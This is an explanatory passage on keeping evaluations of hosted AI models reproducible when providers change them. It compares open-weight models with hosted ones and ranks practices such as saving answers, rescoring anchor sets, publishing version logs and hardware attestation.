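A plan for a hosted model that grades school essays might let the provider update its software freely, as long as the average score on 200 secret essays moved by less than one point. New weights would always need a new name and a new comparison with human graders. Such a plan is feasible because the model, like a medical device, has one stated use. Nobody could write one for every use of a general-purpose model, because no set of tests would cover them all.

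### Why not use open-weight models instead?

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by running an open-weight model on their own machines. This is often the best solution when they need a model only as a tool, for instance to label texts. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera make open-weight models central to their advice. On the congressional tweets, RoBERTa, a small open model that they had trained on labelled examples, came closest to the human coders and got the sign right without any correction. But an open model is not always the better tool, since GPT-5.5 came closer than RoBERTa on another task, which involved newspaper articles about political threats.

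Testing an open model can't answer a question about a hosted one. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether its hosted chatbot gives safe advice has to test that chatbot.

### Which practices are worth the most?

The order below is a judgement about how much confusion each practice would prevent for what it costs.

| Practice | Failure it addresses | Cost | Needs the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
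| Save all prompts and answers | Nobody can later separate a changed judge from a changed system | Storage | No |
| Record exact names, times, access and settings | One name hides two systems | A few lines of code | No |
| Rescore an anchor set at the start and end | The tested model gets the blame for a change in the judge | About 0.4% of calls in the essay study | No |
| Run an open-weight reference model locally | A change in the scoring code goes unnoticed | A suitable computer | No |
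| Publish layered version strings and a dated log | Silent changes to the serving stack | Small, since the company already tracks its releases | Yes |
| Give notice and an overlap period | A trend breaks when an alias moves | Running two versions for a while | Yes |
| Offer log probabilities for a few prompts | Small changes go unnoticed | Little computing, some risk to secrets | Yes |
| Open retired snapshots from time to time | Nobody can repeat a published result | Storage, chips and staff | Yes |
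| Attest configurations in hardware | A provider conceals a change | New hardware and key management | Yes |

Evaluators can adopt the first four practices today. Saving the answers comes first partly because nobody can do it afterwards. An evaluator who has the answers can still draw an anchor set from them a year later.

A regulator would have reason to rank attestation much higher. The other practices work well when changes are innocent, as most known ones seem to have been, but a company could hide a change by leaving it out of the log. That risk hardly matters for a classroom experiment, but it might justify the expense of attestation for a certificate that allows a model to be used in hospitals.
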